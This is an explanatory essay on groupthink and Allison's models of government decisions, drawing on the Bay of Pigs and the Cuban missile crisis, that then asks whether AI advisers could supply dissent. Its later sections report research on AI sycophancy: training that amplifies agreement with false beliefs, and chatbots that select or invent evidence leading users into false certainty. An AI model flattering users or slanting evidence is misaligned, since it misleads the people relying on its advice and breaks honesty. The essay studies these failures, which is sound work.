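# Groupthink, bureaucratic politics and AI advisers as a source of dissent

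## How Janis and Allison explain bad decisions by governments

Small groups of advisers shape many of the gravest decisions governments make, and since the early 1970s psychologists and political scientists have tried to explain why such groups sometimes choose badly even when their members are able. Leaders can now also consult an AI adviser, meaning a language model that a leader, an official or an advisory group uses before people make a decision. It might raise objections that human advisers keep to themselves, or it might flatter the leader and reinforce a premature agreement. Which is more likely depends partly on how the model behaves and partly on why governments make bad decisions. Two accounts of government failure have shaped the discussion for half a century, and both draw heavily on President John F. Kennedy's dealings with Cuba. The psychologist Irving Janis blamed the pressure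 to agree inside close-knit groups. The political scientist Graham Allison looked beyond the group to the routines of large agencies and the bargaining among officials.

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict which words come next, which lets it answer questions, summarise papers and draft arguments. In training on human ratings, people judge the model's answers, and its developer adjusts it to give more of the kind they prefer. People often prefer agreement, so this training can encourage sycophancy, a tendency to tilt answers toward what the user believes or wants to hear. A devil's advocate is a person or AI system assigned to argue against the favoured option, regardless of their own view. The role is far older than computers, and Janis recommended it to policy-making groups.

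### Two decisions about Cuba

In April 1961, a brigade of Cuban exiles trained and equipped by the CIA landed at the Bay of Pigs to start overthrowing Fidel Castro. Castro's forces defeated it within three days. "How could we have been so stupid?" President Kennedy asked afterwards. Janis answered in *Groupthink*, an article based on two years of work on this and other fiascos, that stupidity was not the explanation. The men who let the plan go ahead included Secretary of State Dean Rusk, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara, national security adviser McGeorge Bundy, and the historian Arthur Schlesinger, who worked in the White House.

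Kennedy and his advisers accepted several false assumptions about the Bay of Pigs invasion. They thought that the United States could hide its part in it, that obsolete B-26 bombers could knock out Castro's air force in one surprise attack, that his army was too weak to dislodge a small brigade from its beachhead, and that he could not put down an uprising in support of the brigade. Janis granted that poor intelligence caused many of these errors, but he was struck that none of Kennedy's advisers questioned the CIA's planners about them.

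Several people objected to the plan. Schlesinger set out strong objections in a memorandum to Kennedy and Rusk, but then said almost nothing in the meetings. Senator William Fulbright, whom Kennedy had invited to address the group, spoke against the plan, and Kennedy then moved to the next item without asking for reactions. Three officials outside the group who had learned of the plan took their objections to Rusk, who did not pass them on. At a birthday party, Robert Kennedy, the Attorney General and the President's brother, took Schlesinger aside and told him that the President had made up his mind and that he should not push the matter further.

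The President probably asked more sceptical questions than anyone else in the room, which doesn't fit the usual picture of a leader who wants only good news. But he let the CIA's representatives rebut each doubt immediately, and he did not ask whether anyone else shared it. At the most important meeting, he went round the table for a vote but left out Schlesinger, the only man there he knew to have serious misgivings. As a result, neither the President's questions nor Schlesinger's dissent had much effect.

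Eighteen months later an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. Kennedy assembled the Executive Committee of the National Security Council, or ExComm, which had essentially the same members as the Bay of Pigs group. They spent most of a week in secret weighing six options: doing nothing, diplomatic pressure, a private approach to Castro, invasion, an air strike on the missiles, and a naval blockade. On 22 October 1962 Kennedy announced the blockade, and six days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles.

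In between, Kennedy had changed the way his advisers worked. One member of the ExComm, quoted in Allison's (1968) *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, recalled "fifteen individuals on our own, representing the President and not different departments", and another remembered that rank and protocol had hardly mattered. According to Ermarth's *Book reviews of Essence of Decision*, which reviews Allison's and Janis's books for readers in the intelligence agencies, Kennedy also stayed out of some deliberations to avoid intimidating his subordinates, and he let them reopen questions they had already settled, although this was tiring. Janis took many of his later recommendations from the ExComm and from the officials who had planned the Marshall Plan for European recovery. These recommendations include bringing in outside experts who are free to challenge the core members, and splitting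 the group into subgroups that meet separately and then debate their differences.

At least one of the President's absences had a more mundane cause. By Allison's account, Kennedy flew to Connecticut that Wednesday for a campaign engagement because cancelling might have alerted the Soviet Union. He returned that evening, read a four-page memorandum on where his advisers agreed and disagreed, and decided to miss the night's session as well.

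Because the group's membership had hardly changed between the Bay of Pigs and the missile crisis, Janis could credit the better result to better procedure. That inference is reasonable, but two cases give it only limited support. The advisers of October 1962 had recently been humiliated and now faced a possible nuclear war, and either might have made them careful under any procedure. Ermarth noticed that Janis himself mentioned the nuclear threat, almost as an aside, and thought him weak on why groupthink sometimes fails to appear. The comparison does count against one rival explanation of the Bay of Pigs, that secrecy had shut out the people with the needed expertise, because secrecy also cut the ExComm off from its staffs. Historians with later access to tapes and documents have corrected parts of both stories, but Qureshi (2026), in *The Application of the Theory of Groupthink to the Cuban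 Missile Crisis*, still considers Janis's theory probably the most relevant one for diplomatic historians.

### Groupthink, step by step

Janis defined groupthink as the way people think when the search for agreement becomes so dominant in a cohesive group that it "tends to override realistic appraisal" of the alternatives. He meant the word to sound like George Orwell's newspeak.

In Janis's explanation, certain conditions give rise to a motive, which produces symptoms that lead to defective decisions. The conditions are a group whose members work closely together and like one another, shared values, and a crisis that puts everyone under stress. His remedies imply two more conditions, insulation from outside opinion and a leader who announces a preference at the start. Cohesion alone does not cause bad decisions, since Janis thought that a cohesive group with clear roles and a tradition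 of critical inquiry could probably decide better than any of its members working alone.

Janis distinguished groupthink from silence caused by fear of punishment. He held that as a group grows closer, fearful silence becomes rarer because members who feel accepted feel free to speak, but groupthink becomes more common. Members have adopted the group's norms as their own, so their objections fade before they voice them. Janis's best guess at the reason was that people who share responsibility for grave choices help each other keep their self-esteem and stay calm, partly by agreeing. The *Summary of Irving Janis' Analysis of Foreign Policy Case Studies* describes a similar pattern in a support group he worked with for people trying to quit smoking. The group would have ended if its members had succeeded, and they began to press each other to accept that quitting was nearly impossible.

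So under Janis's theory, an adviser must be unafraid, as a machine presumably is, and must also not absorb the group's view.

From his cases Janis drew eight symptoms:

1. Members share an illusion of invulnerability. When his intelligence chief reported losing track of Japan's aircraft carriers shortly before the attack on Pearl Harbor, Admiral Husband Kimmel joked that they might be rounding Diamond Head, the headland near Honolulu.
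2. They explain warnings away together. In 1964 some of President Lyndon Johnson's advisers predicted that six weeks of bombing would bring North Vietnam to peace talks. Somebody asked what would happen if it did not, and the answer was that another four weeks would.
3. They take the group's morality for granted and leave ethical questions unspoken.
4. They hold a stereotype of the enemy as too evil to negotiate with, or too weak or stupid to resist, as Kennedy's men did with Castro.
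5. They put direct pressure on anyone who voices a doubt.
6. They censor themselves, as Schlesinger did.
7. They take silence for consent and believe themselves unanimous. Kennedy, Rusk and McNamara in fact held widely differing assumptions about the invasion plan.
8. Some of them act as "mindguards", who keep unwelcome information from the leader and the group. Robert Kennedy and Rusk both played this part in 1961.

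Pressure on doubters can be gentle, as it was in Johnson's White House. James Thomson, a historian who served there, described how the inner circle "domesticated" its dissenters. They could keep voicing doubts as long as they said nothing to outsiders and didn't challenge the group's fundamental assumptions. Johnson used to greet one of them, his aide Bill Moyers, with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing." A group can keep a critic and feel better for it without changing its decisions, and the same could happen with a permanent devil's advocate, human or artificial.

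Janis found that these symptoms lead groups to discuss only a few courses of action, often just two. The groups do not reconsider their first preference when they learn of new risks, and they spend little time on whether a rejected option had benefits they missed or faults they could fix. They make little use of the experts in their own organisations. They welcome facts that support the policy and ignore the others, and they prepare no fallback in case officials delay or something goes wrong.

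Janis proposed nine remedies for groupthink. Two concern the leader, who should ask every member to be a critical evaluator (and accept criticism of his own views), and who should state no preference at the outset. Four others bring in more viewpoints: separate groups under different leaders work on the same question, members discuss the group's thinking with trusted colleagues in their own departments, outside experts challenge it, and the group itself divides from time to time. The last three concern the meetings themselves. At least one member plays devil's advocate whenever the group evaluates options, testing the majority's case as a good lawyer would. If a rival country is involved, the group spends a sizeable block of time on its warning signals and writes alternative scenarios of the rival's intentions. After reaching a preliminary agreement, the group holds a "second-chance" meeting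 to air remaining doubts.

Janis's nine remedies are all forms of structured dissent, in which a procedure requires disagreement instead of relying on someone to volunteer it. One is the devil's advocate, and most of the others change who hears what and from whom. Janis admitted that the remedies had drawbacks, including slow debate in a fast crisis, leaks, and hurt feelings that could turn into a struggle with the leader. He also called them "prescriptive hypotheses", because he had no research to show that they worked. Experimenters have since tested several of them.

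### Allison's three models

Allison asked a more general question than Janis did, which was what people assume when they explain a government's actions. He used the missile crisis to compare three sets of assumptions. His comparison began as a conference paper in 1968 and became the book *Essence of Decision* in 1971.

Allison explained the difference between his three models with a game of chess. Someone who sees only the moves will assume that one player is choosing them in order to win. After several games, the observer might suspect that a loose alliance of organisations is playing, each moving its own pieces by its own rules. Or the observer might conclude that several players with different aims share control of the pieces and bargain over every move.

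The rational actor model treats the nation as a single player with goals, a set of options and an estimate of what each option would bring. The nation picks the option whose consequences it values most. On this reading, the United States chose the blockade because it was better than the alternatives. It was firmer than a protest and less abrupt than an air strike. It left the next step to Khrushchev, who could avoid a clash by keeping his ships away. Any fighting would take place at sea in the Caribbean, where the American navy was strongest, and the United States could still use stronger measures later.

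In the organizational process model, government action is the output of agencies following standard routines. Leaders can disturb these routines but cannot really control them, and the routines supply both the information leaders see and the options they choose among. Allison's best illustration is the air strike. Most of the ExComm, including Kennedy, at first favoured a "surgical" strike on the missiles alone. The Air Force, which drew up the plan, already had contingency plans for dealing with Castro, and its procedures required certainty that every missile would be destroyed. It therefore planned a much larger attack, with at least 500 sorties against all missile sites, storage depots and airports, as well as the artillery facing the American base at Guantánamo. The civilians were bewildered. On Sunday 21 October Kennedy again asked the Air Force's commander of tactical forces about a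 limited strike, and the general said he could promise no better than ninety per cent effectiveness.

The estimators had ruled out a surgical strike without careful study, because their papers classed the missiles as "mobile". In the second week of the crisis, civilian experts found that moving and reassembling the missiles took six days. The strike then became an option again.

This episode is hard to reconcile with Janis's use of the ExComm as a model of vigilance. The advisers argued freely, reopened settled questions and consulted the experts, yet for a week they worked from a false estimate on a central point. The error helped steer Kennedy away from bombing Soviet troops, which many people would call a good result, but that was luck, and it is a reason to be careful about judging the quality of a discussion by its outcome.

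The navy provided a second example. McNamara went to its command centre to ask exactly how the navy would intercept the first Soviet ship, and what the officers would do if a captain refused to answer questions. Admiral George Anderson, the Chief of Naval Operations, waved the manual of naval regulations at him and said it was all in there.

The bureaucratic politics model explains government decisions as the result of bargaining among officials with different responsibilities, interests and degrees of power. The result may be something that none of them intended. Allison summed up part of this in the aphorism "where you stand depends on where you sit". In the case of the blockade, the model focuses on who backed each option. While Kennedy was in Connecticut, McNamara argued for a blockade, and Robert Kennedy and Theodore Sorensen, the President's counsel and speechwriter, joined him. These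 were the advisers Kennedy trusted most. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and John McCone, the director of the CIA, favoured the air strike, and Allison judged that Kennedy was influenced more by who they were than by how they argued. Sorensen and Robert Kennedy then set out to persuade the others. At one session Robert Kennedy declared that the President could not possibly order an air strike.

Janis and Allison interpret the same leader's absence differently. Janis argues that leaving the room frees the leader's advisers to think, while Allison describes a coalition that formed while the leader was away and met him at the airport with a memorandum.

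Bargaining and career prudence had also affected what Kennedy knew. In August McCone told him privately that he suspected the Soviet Union was about to put offensive missiles into Cuba, and Kennedy attributed this to McCone's hawkish views. McCone repeated the warning in four telegrams in September, while on his honeymoon on the Riviera. His deputy knew that Kennedy had received the first warning coolly, and was reluctant to circulate the telegrams outside the CIA. The administration was telling Congress and the public that there were no such missiles in Cuba. That month the heads of American intelligence unanimously approved an estimate that the Soviet Union would not send them.

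### Objections to Allison

Krasner (1972), in *Are Bureaucracies Important?*, made the most direct attack on the bureaucratic politics model, arguing that it understates the President's power. He pointed out that the President picks most of the important players and sets the rules, so agency heads are likely to share his values. When the President attends to an issue, he can force the bureaucracy to offer him alternatives, and even when he does not, officials are wary of crossing him. If Krasner is right, leaders are responsible for more bad decisions than Allison allows. His argument also brings back the problem of flattery, because officials who share the President's outlook and fear his anger are less likely to contradict him.

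Twenty years later, Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, examined the logic of all three models and found fault with each. They thought Allison had made the rational actor model too simple for a fair comparison with the other two. It leaves out uncertainty and almost all strategy, the way one government's best move depends on the other's. If the United States inspects Cuba closely, the Soviet Union does better to keep its missiles at home. But if the missiles stay at home, close inspection is a waste, and if the Americans relax, the missiles become worth sending. No fixed pair of choices is stable, so each side does best to keep the other guessing. Surprise and error can therefore arise between two perfectly rational governments, even without groupthink or routine.

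They made two points against the organizational process model. The first was that simple rules can produce complicated, unpredictable behaviour. For example, if you start with 0.4 and repeatedly multiply the number by one minus itself and then by 3.7, you get 0.888, 0.368, 0.8605, 0.4441 and so on, and the results never settle down. The second was that organisations can be more reliable than the people in them. If *n* teams work independently on a problem and each has a probability *p* of solving it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For three teams with even odds, that is 87.5 per cent. The US Navy used this principle when it set several teams to develop one key component of the Polaris missile. The formula holds only if the teams fail independently, and the same condition applies when a leader consults several advisers or several AI models.

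Bendor and Hammond were most critical of the bureaucratic politics model, which they called an "analytical kitchen sink" because it left nothing out. Allison also paid little attention to hierarchy, which matters because a president can dismiss many of the people he is supposed to be bargaining with. He may still need to bargain with officials who have friends in Congress or knowledge he lacks, but Allison did not work out when. Allison also blurred two kinds of disagreement. People who want different things have to bargain, while people who want the same thing but differ about how to get it can try to persuade each other with evidence. Much of the argument in the ExComm may have been of the second kind, and Bendor and Hammond saw no sign that Kennedy had settled for a blockade he did not want.

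The critique perhaps overstates its case here. Allison reports that Kennedy first wanted the air strike and changed his mind for several reasons: his brother's moral objection, his confidence in McNamara, who else supported the strike, and the mistaken Air Force estimate. Some of these reasons are evidence and some are influence, with no sharp line between them. The distinction is still the critique's most useful point for judging an AI adviser, which might well correct a belief but has no obvious way to reconcile officials who want different outcomes.

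Ermarth objected that the organizational and political models need detailed inside information and become speculative where it is missing, as it was for the Soviet side of the crisis. He thought ordinary strategic calculation explained Khrushchev's gamble about as well as anything Allison offered.

Allison and the historian Philip Zelikow kept the three models in the 1999 second edition of *Essence of Decision*, but renamed the organizational process model "organizational behaviour", as Hood's (2020) review in *Crisis Management and Decision-Making* shows. According to Hood, they also extended the claim, holding that the analysis fits decisions below the strategic level, for example in military organisations. The objections weaken the three models as general theory, but they do much less to undermine particular findings such as the air-strike estimate. That finding requires only that one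 office once gave a routine answer and that the President had no other answer to compare it with.

### Where each theory puts the failure

Janis attributes bad decisions to pressure within the group to agree. In his account, some member already has the objection, or would have it if agreement were less comfortable, and the remedy is to draw it out. The clearest example is Schlesinger, who objected to the Bay of Pigs invasion in a memorandum but stayed quiet in the meetings. An AI adviser could help in such a case just by raising the objection in the meeting, provided that the leader then asked who else shared the doubt and did not turn to the planners for a rebuttal.

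In the organizational process model, nobody in the room knows enough to raise the objection. Kennedy did question the Air Force's estimate, but the Air Force itself answered him. A devil's advocate in the ExComm could have attacked the estimate without learning that the missiles classified as "mobile" took six days to move. People who did not depend on the Air Force's classification corrected the mistake in a separate study. An AI adviser with only the Air Force's papers to read would have argued, perhaps very fluently, from the same wrong premise.

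Where officials bargain for their own interests, dissent may be common but make no difference. Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, gave Kennedy a handwritten note warning against the air strike, and later proposed trading American missiles in Turkey and Italy for the Soviet ones in Cuba. In Allison's account, neither Stevenson nor his arguments had much influence. McCone was powerful and his warnings were correct, but his deputy held back later ones because the President had not liked the first. Ermarth described a related problem, "Bossthink", in which analysts almost unconsciously adopt their superiors' views and distort the evidence to fit. Bossthink resembles sycophancy in a language model more closely than anything else in either literature, and it requires only one subordinate and one superior, not a cohesive group.

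## Theoretical arguments for and against AI dissent

Subordinates who drift into agreeing with the boss usually have something to lose, such as their post, a promotion or an invitation to the next meeting. An AI adviser has none of these at stake, and the case for using one as a dissenter begins with this difference. Arguments against the idea start from how developers train these models and how leaders and groups treat advice. Much of the argument on both sides consists of essays and small mathematical models, which can show what follows from certain assumptions but not how often those assumptions hold.

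### The case for an artificial sceptic

In 1961 Robert Kennedy took Schlesinger aside at a party and told him to stop pressing his doubts. A language model isn't subject to that kind of social pressure, although someone can rewrite its instructions. It will raise an objection for the tenth time as readily as for the first. It can argue for an air strike and then for a blockade without anyone wondering which side it really supports. It also avoids one drawback that Janis admitted his remedies had, because a leader can harshly criticize its argument without hurting anyone's feelings.

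Forrest Woolley and Richard McConnell, two retired officers at the US Army Command and General Staff College, turned these points into a design for an AI "Chief Skeptic". Its main job, as described in *The Case for Engineering an AI Partner for Intellectual Honesty* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), would be to institutionalise doubt. It would use a method that Richards Heuer set out in a CIA text on intelligence analysis. The analyst lists several competing explanations, checks each piece of evidence against each one, and keeps the explanation that best fits all the evidence. Woolley and McConnell think this would have overturned the case that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, because the idea that Saddam Hussein was bluffing explained the lack of concrete evidence much better.

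The Chief Skeptic would also reject phrases such as "it's likely" and insist on a probability. Before the space shuttle Challenger's fatal launch in 1986, it would have asked for the calculated chance of catastrophic failure, given what engineers knew about the booster seals in the cold. It would act as a red team, attacking a plan's assumptions or arguing from the adversary's side.

These are sensible requests, but all the examples are disasters whose causes are now well known, so it is easy to imagine the question that would have prevented each one. Asking for a number doesn't guarantee a good one. When Kennedy asked about a limited air strike in October 1962, he got a percentage, but it didn't expose the Air Force's mistake about how quickly the missiles could be moved. Woolley and McConnell also call their sceptic "incorruptible". They know that a compliant assistant would reinforce its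 users' biases, and they treat compliance as something engineers can design out, but whether engineers can do so is the main point in dispute.

### Two opposite fears

The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo fears that AI will amplify leaders' biases by "handing them back their own assumptions with the authority of objective analysis" (*What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, 2026). Chivvis and Kavanagh worried instead that everyone in the room would adopt the model's view (*How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, 2024).

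Chivvis and Kavanagh, then both at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, discussed a hypothetical Chinese blockade of Taiwan with experts on technology and the region. They concluded that AI could weaken groupthink or make it worse. An assistant might offer unusual ideas, argue against the preferred strategy, and check that the group had considered every major alternative. That would help counter the tendency to fix on whichever option came up first or most recently. But if members trusted the system too much, they might converge on whatever it recommended. One participant compared an AI at the meeting to Henry Kissinger at the table. Under time pressure, even experienced people with good ideas might not contradict the AI.

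The experts at the workshop did not themselves behave like this. When Chivvis and Kavanagh offered them a hypothetical assistant that proposed military options, they immediately wanted to know how it worked and to weigh its advice against that of the people present. They treated the AI as one more adviser whose reliability had to be established, and the discussion slowed down. But it is easier to be wary of a hypothetical assistant than of one that has already been useful. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports an experiment in which specialists went along with a real AI agent's randomly chosen leanings on 86 per cent of analytical decisions.

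Fears about flattery and deference call for different remedies. If the problem is flattery, the model should be more independent of its user. But a more independent and more impressive model could worsen deference, meaning that people adopt an adviser's view without an independent check. The two problems can also combine. If a leader puts a favoured plan to a model before a meeting and then reads its polished case for the plan aloud, advisers who disagree have to contradict both the leader and the model. The leader has also broken Janis's advice to state no preference at the outset.

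### Why subordinates become yes-men

In *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, the economist Prendergast (1993) traced flattery to the way firms judge their staff. When a firm cannot measure the quality of someone's work directly, it relies on the supervisor's subjective evaluation, which gives workers a reason to conform to the supervisor's opinion.

The Overcoming Bias post *Why Yes Men* gives a plain version of the model. A boss wants to estimate a number X. An employee can work to obtain an estimate S, which becomes more accurate the harder he works. The boss has a rougher estimate of her own, B. If nobody will ever learn the true X, the boss can reward effort only by paying the employee more the closer his report comes to B.

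Suppose the employee loses pay in proportion to the square of the gap between his report and the boss's opinion, B. His best report is then his best forecast of B. If he knows only that B equals the truth, X, plus some random error, then E[B | S] = E[X | S], so his best forecast of B is also his best estimate of X, and he reports honestly. If he learns B, he reports B, and his own research is no use to him. If he has only a hint of B, his report falls somewhere between these two cases.

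This kind of reward corrupts advice only when the subordinate can learn what the boss thinks. Overcoming Bias concludes that the boss should hide her opinion until the last possible moment. Janis gave leaders much the same advice, but he was worried about the comfort of agreeing, not about pay. Bosses often announce their opinions anyway. The post suggests that they may want to display dominance, or that their own superiors may judge them by whether their subordinates agree with them.

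Prendergast found that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay to keep its workers honest, and that the desire to conform tends to centralise decisions. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, showed in reply that a well-designed "integrity contract" can secure both effort and honesty. Yes-men are therefore not inevitable, but the solution relies on contracts that presidents do not write for cabinet secretaries. Prendergast's original problem also fits foreign policy well, because nobody finds out what would have happened if the President had chosen the other option.

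### Training as a performance review

A language model trained on human ratings goes through something like this review. Raters usually compare answers in pairs, and a second program, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by scoring each answer. The developer then trains the language model to earn high scores.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) increases sycophancy, which they defined as endorsing a false belief that the user has stated or implied. They took pairs of answers in which one endorses the false belief and the other corrects it, and averaged the log-odds that raters prefer the endorsement. Under the usual assumption that these odds depend only on the difference between the two answers' scores, the reward model favours endorsement exactly when the average is positive.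 Raters could therefore mildly prefer endorsement in most pairs and still produce a reward that favours correction, if they strongly preferred correction in a few.

Training then multiplies the probability of each answer by e<sup>βr</sup>, where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the training, and rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Suppose a model initially endorses a false belief 40 per cent of the time, and endorsing the belief earns one point more than correcting it. After training, the model will endorse the belief 64 per cent of the time with β = 1, and 83 per cent with β = 2. A slight preference for agreement among the raters can therefore make the model much more likely to agree.

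The effect nearly disappears when the untrained model already gives one answer a very high probability, because there is little probability to shift. It is largest when the model could plausibly have given either answer, as on questions with mixed evidence, where a leader most needs advice.

Ratings can favour correction over flattery. When Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models on factual questions to which the user had suggested a wrong answer, agreement scored higher than correction on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. On the rest, selecting answers by their reward pushed the model toward correcting the user. But the fully trained model was more sycophantic overall than the version from before this stage of training. Commercial models are also sycophantic in use. Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Science* that models affirmed people's actions 49 per cent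 more often than other people did.

An AI model closely, but not exactly, resembles the employee in Prendergast's firm, who slants a report to please one particular boss. The model's raters are usually strangers who scored its answers before the leader used it, and it learns from them a general habit of endorsing whatever opinion a question conveys. This helps in one respect, because a leader can start a fresh conversation with a model and leave the opinion out, but cannot easily hide it from staff who sit in the same meetings. The wording also has to be neutral, because a question such as "why do these so-called experts keep exaggerating the risk?" gives the opinion away.

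Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that sycophancy will be worst when the person who writes the question also rates the answer, because that person then rewards the model for repeating their own mistakes. If they are right, a government that tuned a model on its ministers' ratings of their own briefings would train it to tell ministers what they already believe, as workers in Prendergast's firm do with their managers.

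Their proposed remedy is the counterpart of an integrity contract. The developer subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief, and sets the penalty just high enough to stop training from making the model more agreeable than it was at the start. This requires a reliable way to detect agreement, which is hard when a model agrees through emphasis rather than explicitly. The developer also has to know which beliefs are false. That is feasible for trivia but much less so for a rival government's intentions, where flattery is rewarded in the first place because there is no independent measure of the truth.

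### What a flatterer's agreement is worth

Suppose a leader answers 70 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly, and an adviser working independently answers 80 per cent correctly. In a hundred decisions, both will be right in 56, only the adviser in 24, only the leader in 14, and neither in 6. An honest adviser therefore agrees with the leader 62 times, and the leader is right in 56 of those, or about 90 per cent. Now suppose the adviser simply endorses the leader's view in a randomly chosen share of cases.

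| Adviser | How often the adviser agrees | Leader right, given agreement | Leader right, given disagreement | Decisions right if the leader yields to every objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 62% | 90% | 37% | 80% |
| Flatters half the time | 81% | 78% | 37% | 75% |
| Always flatters | 100% | 70% | never occurs | 70% |

When the pure flatterer agrees, the leader learns nothing about whether he is right. The half-flatterer's agreement is some evidence that he is right, but much weaker evidence than it seems. The half-flatterer's disagreement is as informative as the honest adviser's, because this adviser objects only when giving an honest opinion, but it comes less often. The honest adviser warns the leader of 24 of his 30 mistakes, and the half-flatterer warns him of 12.

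A leader who knows how often the adviser flatters can lower his confidence from 90 to 78 per cent, but he still misses the twelve warnings. A leader who thinks the adviser is honest misses them too and is also overconfident. The example assumes that the adviser flatters at random, which limits the harm. If the adviser flatters mainly when the leader sounds certain, the missing warnings concern the decisions that the leader is least likely to reconsider on his own.

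Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, reached a similar conclusion with a more general model. They assumed that an AI has better information than its user about a fact that affects the user's welfare, and that its objective includes both accuracy and how well off the user feels. This gives it an incentive to tilt its advice toward what the user would like to believe. Sophisticated users anticipate the tilt and filter out the predictable part, but they still learn less than they would from an honest adviser because the AI also makes its messages less responsive to the facts. Naive users mistake the tilt for information, so their political preferences influence their factual beliefs and they become more polarised.

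In the model, better-informed users get more informative and less tilted advice, so the leader who most needs good advice gets the worst. Greater sophistication can help users interpret the advice but make the advice itself worse. The distortion does the most damage when what a person wants differs from what they already believe, which is the reverse of the usual picture of an echo chamber. One way to understand this is that a leader who wants an invasion and already expects it to succeed has few doubts for a flatterer to remove, while one who wants it but suspects it will fail can be talked out of a sound doubt. Kennedy, who asked sceptical questions about the Bay of Pigs plan but let it go ahead, may have been in a similar position.

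How much of this carries over to real chatbots depends on whether they behave as if they cared about the user's feelings in the way that Egorov and Sonin assumed. A simpler model gives a more cheerful answer. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, imagined two users who lean in opposite directions and consult an AI that has seen one piece of evidence and tilts its message toward each user's leaning. If their choices differ by Δμ before they get advice, the advice changes the gap by

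w[2(β − β̂) − Δμ],

where w depends on how much weight they give the advice, β is the actual amount of flattery and β̂ is the amount they expect. If they expect the right amount, the flattery cancels out and the gap shrinks by wΔμ, since both users move toward the same evidence. The advice drives them apart only if they underestimate the flattery by more than half of the original gap. In an accompanying experiment, Conlon and Schwardmann found that advice from a measurably sycophantic model did, on average, move people away from their initial leanings.

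The two models differ mainly in how flattery affects the advice. In the simpler one, flattery is added to the advice, and users can discount it. In Egorov and Sonin's model, flattery also makes the advice less informative, and users can't recover what the AI left out by discounting the flattery.

Long conversations add another danger, because the user's stated opinion affects the reply, which then affects the user's next opinion. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a user who follows the rules of probability perfectly. The user starts undecided about a claim and talks to a chatbot for a hundred rounds. In each round the user states an opinion, and the chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60 per cent chance of pointing toward the truth. An impartial chatbot reports one of them at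 random, while a sycophantic one reports, or invents, whatever best supports the opinion the user has just given. Chandra and colleagues counted the conversations in which the user became at least 99 per cent certain of something false.

When the user assumed the chatbot was impartial, this almost never happened if the chatbot really was impartial, and it happened half the time if the chatbot always flattered. Warning the user about flattery and restricting the chatbot to true statements each helped a good deal, but even together they did not eliminate the problem. Once the user knew about the flattery, moderate flattery did more damage than extreme flattery, because the user soon noticed a chatbot that agreed with everything. A chatbot that selected from true facts also misled the informed user more often than one that made things up, probably because selection is harder to detect.

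This last result is the most troubling for a government, because a leader could be misled by accurate reports that all supported his first guess. Requiring an AI adviser to cite real intelligence reports for everything it tells the leader would stop it from inventing evidence, but it would not remove this risk.

### How many advisers are five models?

Leaders who distrust one model can consult several. This helps less if the models have correlated errors, mistakes that several advisers make on the same cases. Bendor and Hammond's calculation for the Polaris teams assumed that the teams failed independently. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used a formula from the statistician Leslie Kish that relaxes this assumption. If n advisers have errors with an average correlation r, they are worth

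n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent advisers.

The formula comes from the variance of the average of several opinions. If each opinion has an error of variance v and the errors are independent, the average of n opinions has variance v/n. If every pair of errors has correlation r, the variance rises to v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The effective number is the number of independent advisers whose average would have the same variance.

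Five advisers with a correlation of r = 0.6 are equivalent to 5/3.4, or about 1.5, independent advisers. Ten are equivalent to about 1.6, and the number never exceeds 1/r, here about 1.7, however many the leader adds. Correlations this high are realistic, since Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured 0.56 among three leading models from different companies.

Hossain and colleagues caution that the effective number does not predict how often a majority vote will be right. It also does not directly give the chance that at least one adviser notices a flaw, which matters most for dissent. Suppose that each of five advisers spots a flawed plan 80 per cent of the time. If they work independently, all five will miss the flaw about three times in ten thousand. Suppose instead that they all reach the same verdict for the same reasons in 60 per cent of cases and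 judge independently in the rest, which also gives r = 0.6. All five now miss the flaw 12 per cent of the time. That is better than a single adviser's 20 per cent, but hundreds of times worse than if they worked independently. If every model has heard the leader's opinion and leans toward it, they will tend to fail together when the leader is wrong.

The formula also applies to people who consult the same AI model. Five departments whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to 2.8 independent advisers. If they all begin to draft their papers with the same AI model and the correlation rises to 0.6, they are equivalent to only 1.5, even if every paper has improved. This makes the convergence in Conlon and Schwardmann's model less reassuring, because a hawk and a dove who both move toward the same evidence bring less disagreement to the meeting. That is a gain if the AI model was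 right. If it was wrong, Janis's second-chance meeting would not help much, because the members would actually agree and have no suppressed doubts to raise.

### Leaders who suspect disloyalty

An adviser's dissent is also useless if the leader ignores it. Presidents often have people around them who want to weaken them to benefit another faction, so they learn to watch for sabotage and discourage disloyalty. They have usually reached office through a series of victories that rewarded self-confidence. The argument is that such a leader may accept a clear new fact, but when the facts are unclear he will discount sound dissent along with malicious dissent, regardless of its source. In August 1962, for example, Kennedy attributed McCone's correct warning about Soviet missiles to McCone's hawkish views.

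Suppose that the leader who is right 70 per cent of the time has some disloyal advisers, one in five, who oppose whatever he favours, and that he can't tell which they are. When an adviser objects, the leader's chance of being right is now 50 per cent, rather than the 37 per cent it would be if all his advisers were loyal. If more than one in five are disloyal, he is more likely to be right than wrong despite the objection, and he does better to ignore it unless it comes with reasons he can assess. A leader who discounts dissent is therefore not necessarily vain, because reflexive opposition makes objections less informative, just as flattery does with agreement.

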